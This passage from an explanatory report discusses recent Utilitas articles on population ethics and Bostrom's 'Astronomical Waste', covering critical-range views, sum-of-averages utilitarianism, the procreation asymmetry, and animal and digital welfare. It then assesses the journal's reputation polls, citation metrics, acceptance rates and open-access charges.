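If everyone's life improves and one extra person is born with a welfare level within the critical range, the result may be incomparable with the original, though most people would call it better. Gustafsson acknowledges this worry and notes that Broome's view has much the same problem. Elliott Thornley raises a related objection about lives that contain nothing good or bad. Suppose existing people gain 1,000 units of welfare in total and 200 such blank lives are added, each at level zero. Measured from a level of 10, the world is worse by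 1,000, and measured from −10 it is better by 3,000. On the critical-range view the two outcomes are therefore incomparable, so adding blank lives can prevent a large benefit to existing people from making the world better.

At the scale of Bostrom's future, a larger population still adds vast value if everyone's welfare is well above the range. But if enough people's welfare falls within the range, their lives could make survival incomparable with extinction, however well off everyone else is.

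### Averaging by year of birth

One objection to average utilitarianism is that if the value of a new life depends on how it compares with the average of all lives ever lived, archaeologists could discover something about the ancient Egyptians that makes it bad to have a child today. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposed to avoid this by taking the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in each year and then adding up the averages for all years. He assigns people to their year of birth because if he used their year of death, for instance, cutting a life short could sometimes raise the total.

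Grill finds the view attractive because many people care that humanity continues and flourishes, but not about how many people are alive at once. He accepts that the view has its own repugnant conclusion, that five million years of people at welfare level 1,000 are worth no more than five billion years of people at level 1. He also admits that a single happy person who clones herself on her deathbed, generation after generation, could be better than a large and thriving population. He recommends averaging only for future lives with positive welfare, and leaves the value of other lives to a broader theory.

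Tarsney, Geruso and Spears replied in the journal in December 2023 with *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*. Their main example compares two outcomes for the same three people. In the first, their lifetime welfare is 31, 21 and 11. In the second, each person has one unit less, and the person with 21 in the first outcome is born in the later period instead of the earlier one.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
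|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 31 and 21, average 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Second outcome | 30 | 20 and 10, average 15 | 45 |

Every person is worse off, yet the score rises from 37 to 45. Moving the middle person raises the average in both periods, as in Will Rogers's joke that people leaving Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Neither the total view nor the ordinary average view would count this as an improvement. This objection is more damaging than the deathbed cloning one because it doesn't depend on intuitions about population size.

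Tarsney and colleagues also think the Egyptian problem returns in another form. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider how people in Egypt were doing at the time, although neither could have known the other existed. Relativity makes the problem worse, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant births happened in the same year. This would matter for a civilisation spread across a supercluster, though it hardly matters on Earth.

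Grill holds that the future's vast value comes from its length, not from how many people live at once. Giving every person an identical twin would leave the total value unchanged, so the number of people around each star would add nothing. Bostrom's preference for safety over speed could still hold, because it depends only on the future's length.

### Happy children and miserable ones

Many people believe that it is wrong to create a miserable child but permissible not to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Some try to explain it with theories in which an act's permissibility depends on whether the agent actually does it. On one such theory, an act is permissible if no alternative would have been better for the people who actually exist. On this theory, a couple who stay childless wrong nobody, because the happy child they might have had never exists.

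*The Parent Trap* (Kaczmarek and Campbell, 2025) presents a case that these theories get wrong. In it, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable, though she would still enjoy being a parent. There is a cure, but it would require a great sacrifice from her.

| Wilma's choice | Wilma's welfare | Her child's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 10 | no child |
| Have a child without the cure | 12 | −1 |
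| Take the cure and have a child | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma stays childless, she is the only actual person, and she would have been better off with a miserable child, so the theory implies that staying childless is wrong. Having the child without the cure is also wrong, because the cure would have raised their combined welfare from 11 to 12. Wilma must therefore create a happy child and end up at 2 instead of 10, which is the kind of duty the asymmetry was supposed to rule out.

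Kaczmarek and Campbell show that every theory of this type in the literature has the problem. They construct two new ones that avoid it, but these sometimes permit people to create miserable lives. Their argument doesn't rule out other explanations of the asymmetry. One is that we should aim to minimise harm, which would permit Wilma to stay childless.

If there is no reason to create happy people, but there is reason not to create miserable ones, then a huge future population adds nothing when everyone is happy and counts against the future when some are miserable. That would reverse much of Bostrom's argument. But the asymmetry as stated is a weaker claim about what people may do, and it may be permissible not to create a happy life even if creating it would make the world better. The paper therefore removes one defense of the asymmetry without showing that future happy lives have value.

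### Animals and digital minds

Gary David O'Brien's 2024 Utilitas article "Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion" brings animals into the debate over totalism (another name for the total view). Animals make the repugnant conclusion harder to dismiss as a fantasy, because insects already vastly outnumber people, whereas nobody expects to choose between ten billion excellent human lives and a trillion barely good ones. If an insect's life had a welfare of 0.002, a quadrillion such lives would total 2 × 10^12, twice the total for the ten billion excellent human lives.

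On the total view, much of the future's value may depend on animals. Human extinction would not end their lives, and how bad it would be would depend partly on whether people would have made those lives better or worse. If settlers took animals into space, the number of good or bad animal lives could become astronomical.

"Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons: Important, Difficult, and Potentially Tractable" (Bob Fischer and Jeff Sebo, 2024) discusses comparing the welfare of beings made of different materials, such as a human and a digital mind. Such comparisons are relevant to the value of the future lives in Bostrom's larger estimate, which are all those of simulated people.

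The exact value of a simulated life relative to a biological one matters far less here than whether simulated people have welfare at all, and whether their lives are good. Even if a simulated life were worth only a millionth of a biological one, his 10^38 simulated lives would be worth as much as 10^32 biological lives, still a billion times his estimate for biological humans alone. But if simulated people feel nothing, their lives have no value on the total view, and if their lives are slightly bad, creating so many of them would be an enormous loss.

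A civilisation that had to divide resources between biological and digital people would need a more precise comparison. Giving digital minds their own critical level would not easily solve the problem, since Williamson argues that setting a separate level for any group of beings fails for much the same reasons as it does with mice.

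## How do philosophers rate Utilitas, and how much is it cited?

Cambridge University Press describes Utilitas as "one of the leading international journals in ethics". The best evidence of whether philosophers agree comes from two polls by Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law at the University of Chicago. He asked readers of his blog, Leiter Reports, to rank journals that specialise in moral and political philosophy, and Utilitas came fifth both times. More than 310 people voted in 2018 (*The best journals specializing in moral and/or political philosophy*), and the 2022 poll received 329 votes (*Specialist journals that publish the best articles in moral and/or political philosophy*).

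### Fifth place, twice

Both polls used the Condorcet method, in which voters rank the journals and the software counts, for every pair, how many voters placed each one above the other. A journal that beats every other journal in these comparisons is the Condorcet winner, and *Ethics* was the winner in both years. The method suits this question because a simple vote for the best journal would reveal little about the journals that almost nobody ranks first.

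| Utilitas against | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* (first) | lost 246–16 | lost 251–13 |
| *Journal of Moral Philosophy* (fourth) | lost 131–104 | lost 135–128 |
| The journal in sixth place | beat *Oxford Studies in Metaethics* 114–108 | beat *Economics and Philosophy* 116–111 |

The votes for the two journals in a contest add up to fewer than the number of voters, presumably because people left journals they don't read unranked. In 2022, for example, about a hundred of the 329 voters expressed no preference between Utilitas and *Economics and Philosophy*.

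*Ethics* beat Utilitas by about nineteen to one in 2022, but Utilitas's contests with the journals ranked near it were nearly even. Utilitas would have beaten the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* if four people who preferred that journal had switched, and would have lost to *Economics and Philosophy* if three of its own supporters had. One reader sorted the 2022 results into groups, starting a new group wherever a vote wasn't close, and Utilitas fell into a group of six that ran from third place to eighth. This grouping describes its standing more fairly than its rank of fifth does. The gap above Utilitas was clearer in 2018, when Leiter called the top four "pretty solidly the top four".

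The voters were self-selected readers of one blog. Leiter noticed a late surge in 2022 for *Economics and Philosophy* and for *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, and wondered whether their supporters had rallied votes. A reader who followed the voting reported that Utilitas also gained late, with many of its votes arriving on the third day, after three other journals had held third, fourth and fifth place for the first two days. The software is supposed to block repeat votes from the same internet address, but one commenter doubted that this would stop a determined editor. Nothing prevents an editor from asking friends to vote, either.

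Another commenter suspected that people favour journals they have published in, which would help journals that publish more papers. The list also combined fields whose members rarely read each other's work. One specialist in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, had never heard of *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* before the poll.

Utilitas also ranked fifth among ethics journals, behind the same four, in an earlier Leiter poll that included general philosophy journals. The 2022 result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, although polls on the same blog probably share many voters and those voters' biases.

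The 2022 poll appears to be the latest. Since then, the editorial boards of the journals in second and third place, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, have resigned and started new journals, so readers of the blog have asked for another poll.

### Four citation measures

Cambridge University Press's *2026 Journals Collections Price List* (2026) gives the latest impact factor, and the publisher's *Journal metrics* gives three other figures without stating their year.

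| Measure | Utilitas | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Impact factor (Clarivate, 2024) | 1.0 | Citations in one year to what the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles in those two years |
| CiteScore | 1.9 | Citations over four years to papers from the same four years, divided by the number of papers |
| SNIP | 1.852 | Citations per paper, adjusted for how heavily papers in the field cite other work |
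| SCImago Journal Rank (SJR) | 0.649 | Citations per paper, with more weight for citations from prestigious journals |

The first two figures are consistent, since a paper has more time to collect citations over four years. SNIP is the most useful for comparing journals in different fields. A SNIP of 1 is roughly average, so Utilitas does well for a journal in a field where authors cite sparingly.

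An impact factor of 1.0 is respectable in philosophy, though it would be poor in medicine. The same price list gives 0.7 for *Philosophy*, 1.1 for the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, and 11.3 for *Acta Numerica*, a mathematics journal. Universidad Complutense de Madrid's *Databases and repositories* reports that one of the university's own journals ranked 160th out of 336 in Clarivate's philosophy category with an impact factor of 0.2, so Utilitas must be well inside the top half.

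SCImago also sorts the journals in each subject into four equal groups, or quartiles, by SJR. Utilitas is very probably in the top quartile for philosophy, since the Bulletin of the Section of Logic's *Bibliometric Indicators 2025* (2026) reports that the Bulletin is in that quartile with an SJR of only 0.44.

Other websites rate Utilitas differently because they use different data. Journal Metrics, a site unconnected with Cambridge's page of that name, puts it in the second quartile for philosophy. The site uses OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, to calculate its own score, an average of 0.5 citations. About a fifth of the works in its recent sample are book reviews, which are rarely cited. The site also ranks Utilitas 1,081st out of 1,171 neuroscience journals, which shows that some automatic rankings are unreliable.

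Even the better figures can change a lot from year to year because Utilitas publishes so little. Cambridge counted only 13 articles in 2024. If a journal publishes thirty articles over two years, thirty citations give it an impact factor of 1.0, and six more citations to a single paper would raise that to 1.2. Cambridge has signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which opposes judging individual papers by the journal they appear in, and it warns readers not to use these figures that way.

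### Why reputation and citations diverge

Philosophers often rate a journal quite differently from what its citations suggest. The *American Journal of Bioethics* came 23rd in Leiter's 2018 poll, although a commenter gave its impact factor as 6.5, more than five times that of *Ethics*. In 2022 the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* came 15th, but another commenter believed it had the best Google Scholar citation figures of any journal on the list.

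Part of the explanation is that doctors and health researchers read and cite bioethics journals but don't vote in a philosophers' poll, and many of the philosophers who do vote never read those journals. Citation habits also differ between branches of philosophy. The commenter who brought up the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* suggested that reputation may lag behind what people now read. In political science, by contrast, the journals with the best reputations also tend to be the most cited.

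A two-year citation measure also misses most replies to philosophy papers, which may take years to appear. In 2016, CitEc, the citation service of the economics index RePEc, found no citations to the 61 items that Utilitas had published in the previous two years, but eight to the 169 items from the previous five (*Utilitas / Cambridge University Press*, last updated in December 2017). The numbers are low because CitEc covers only economics, but they show that a journal can score zero on a two-year measure while people still cite its older papers.

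### "Astronomical Waste" and the typical article

According to the same CitEc page, the index had 985 items from Utilitas by the end of 2016. CitEc's list of the most cited can hold fifty items but has only 39, apparently because no others had any citations. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which argues for putting safety before speed, was on the list with one citation. That put it ahead of more than nine hundred items, including book reviews, but well behind the most cited item, a paper by Mozaffar Qizilbash on Amartya Sen and Mill, which had eight.

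A later edition of CitEc's list ranks Bostrom's paper seventh, with at most nine citations. Liam Shields's "The Prospects for Sufficientarianism", on the view that justice requires everyone to have enough, is first with 15. Economists cite Utilitas mainly for its work on how to distribute welfare. CitEc misses most of the philosophers and effective altruists who discuss Bostrom, so its count is a poor guide to his total influence. But even economists now cite his paper far more than is typical for the journal.

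The typical item in *Utilitas* has been cited once or not at all. Cambridge University Press' *Most cited* ranks everything in the journal by the publisher's own count, which is broader than CitEc's. The items ranked 661 to 680, which include the front matter of a 1999 issue, have one citation each, and the journal has published more than 1,300 items in all. The typical count would be higher for research articles alone, because the list includes hundreds of short reviews.

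### How hard is it to get in?

Utilitas appears to have published no acceptance rate or review times since Miller's letter of 2019. The Philosophy Journal Insight Project (PJIP, 2024) asked philosophy journals for their 2023 figures and collected others from journals' websites, but it does not list Utilitas. The American Philosophical Association instead invites authors to report how long they waited and whether the journal accepted their paper, as Blog of the APA's *Journal Surveys* explains. These reports can help an author choose a journal, but they come only from people who decide to file them, so they can't replace a count of all submissions.

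Miller's acceptance rate of 18.8 per cent was close to the average of 21.1 per cent that PJIP found across fifty philosophy journals. The leading ethics journals are far more selective, with *Ethics* accepting 1.5 per cent and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* 3.3 per cent.

Two new rival journals have published figures for their first year. *Political Philosophy* opened in January 2024, after the publisher Wiley removed Robert Goodin as editor of the *Journal of Political Philosophy* and the whole editorial board resigned (Edwards 2025, *Political Philosophy's first year at OLH*). The former editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* founded *Free & Equal* later that year.

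| Journal | Period | Submissions | Accepted | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitas | Twelve months, reported in 2019 | 96 | 18.8% | First decision in just under 27 days on average |
| *Political Philosophy* | First year, from January 2024 | 374 | 7% | 92% of decisions within two months |
| *Free & Equal* | September 2024 to September 2025 | 388 | 4.6% | First decision in 38 days on average |

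*Free & Equal* accepted 18 papers, about as many as Utilitas did under Miller, but from four times as many submissions. Its standards aren't necessarily four times as high, because Utilitas has a narrower scope and many authors rule themselves out before submitting, whereas the new journals take papers from across political philosophy or public affairs. A low acceptance rate can also reflect many hopeless submissions.

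The speeds are harder to compare because the share of desk rejections differs between journals. PJIP found that philosophy journals took an average of 14.2 days to desk-reject a paper and 94.7 days to review one externally. Utilitas under Miller was probably fast by that standard, but his figures are little use to authors now that submissions are closed.

### Who pays

Utilitas has used a model called Research Open since the first issue of 2024, according to a notice from Cambridge University Press. Its new research articles are free to read and share under a Creative Commons licence. Book reviews and most other non-research pieces normally stay behind a paywall, as does the archive. All 13 articles that Cambridge counted for 2024 were open access.

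The author, their university or a funder may have to pay instead of readers. The article processing charge for 2026 is £2,610 or $3,655, up from Cambridge's standard £2,460 or $3,550 the year before. Cambridge asks for it only after accepting a paper, and many authors don't pay it themselves because their university has an agreement with the press or a funder covers it. According to the press's *OA Journal Flip FAQs*, it often waives the charge for authors without such funding. *Political Philosophy* and *Free & Equal* charge neither authors nor readers. Their publisher, the Open Library of Humanities, gets its money from a consortium of libraries, an arrangement known as diamond open access.

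Libraries can still subscribe to Utilitas, at £193 or $351 for 2026. A separate subscription includes temporary access to the whole archive. A library that subscribes through a Cambridge package gets only the volumes from 2004 onwards, which exclude "Astronomical Waste", published in the 2003 volume.
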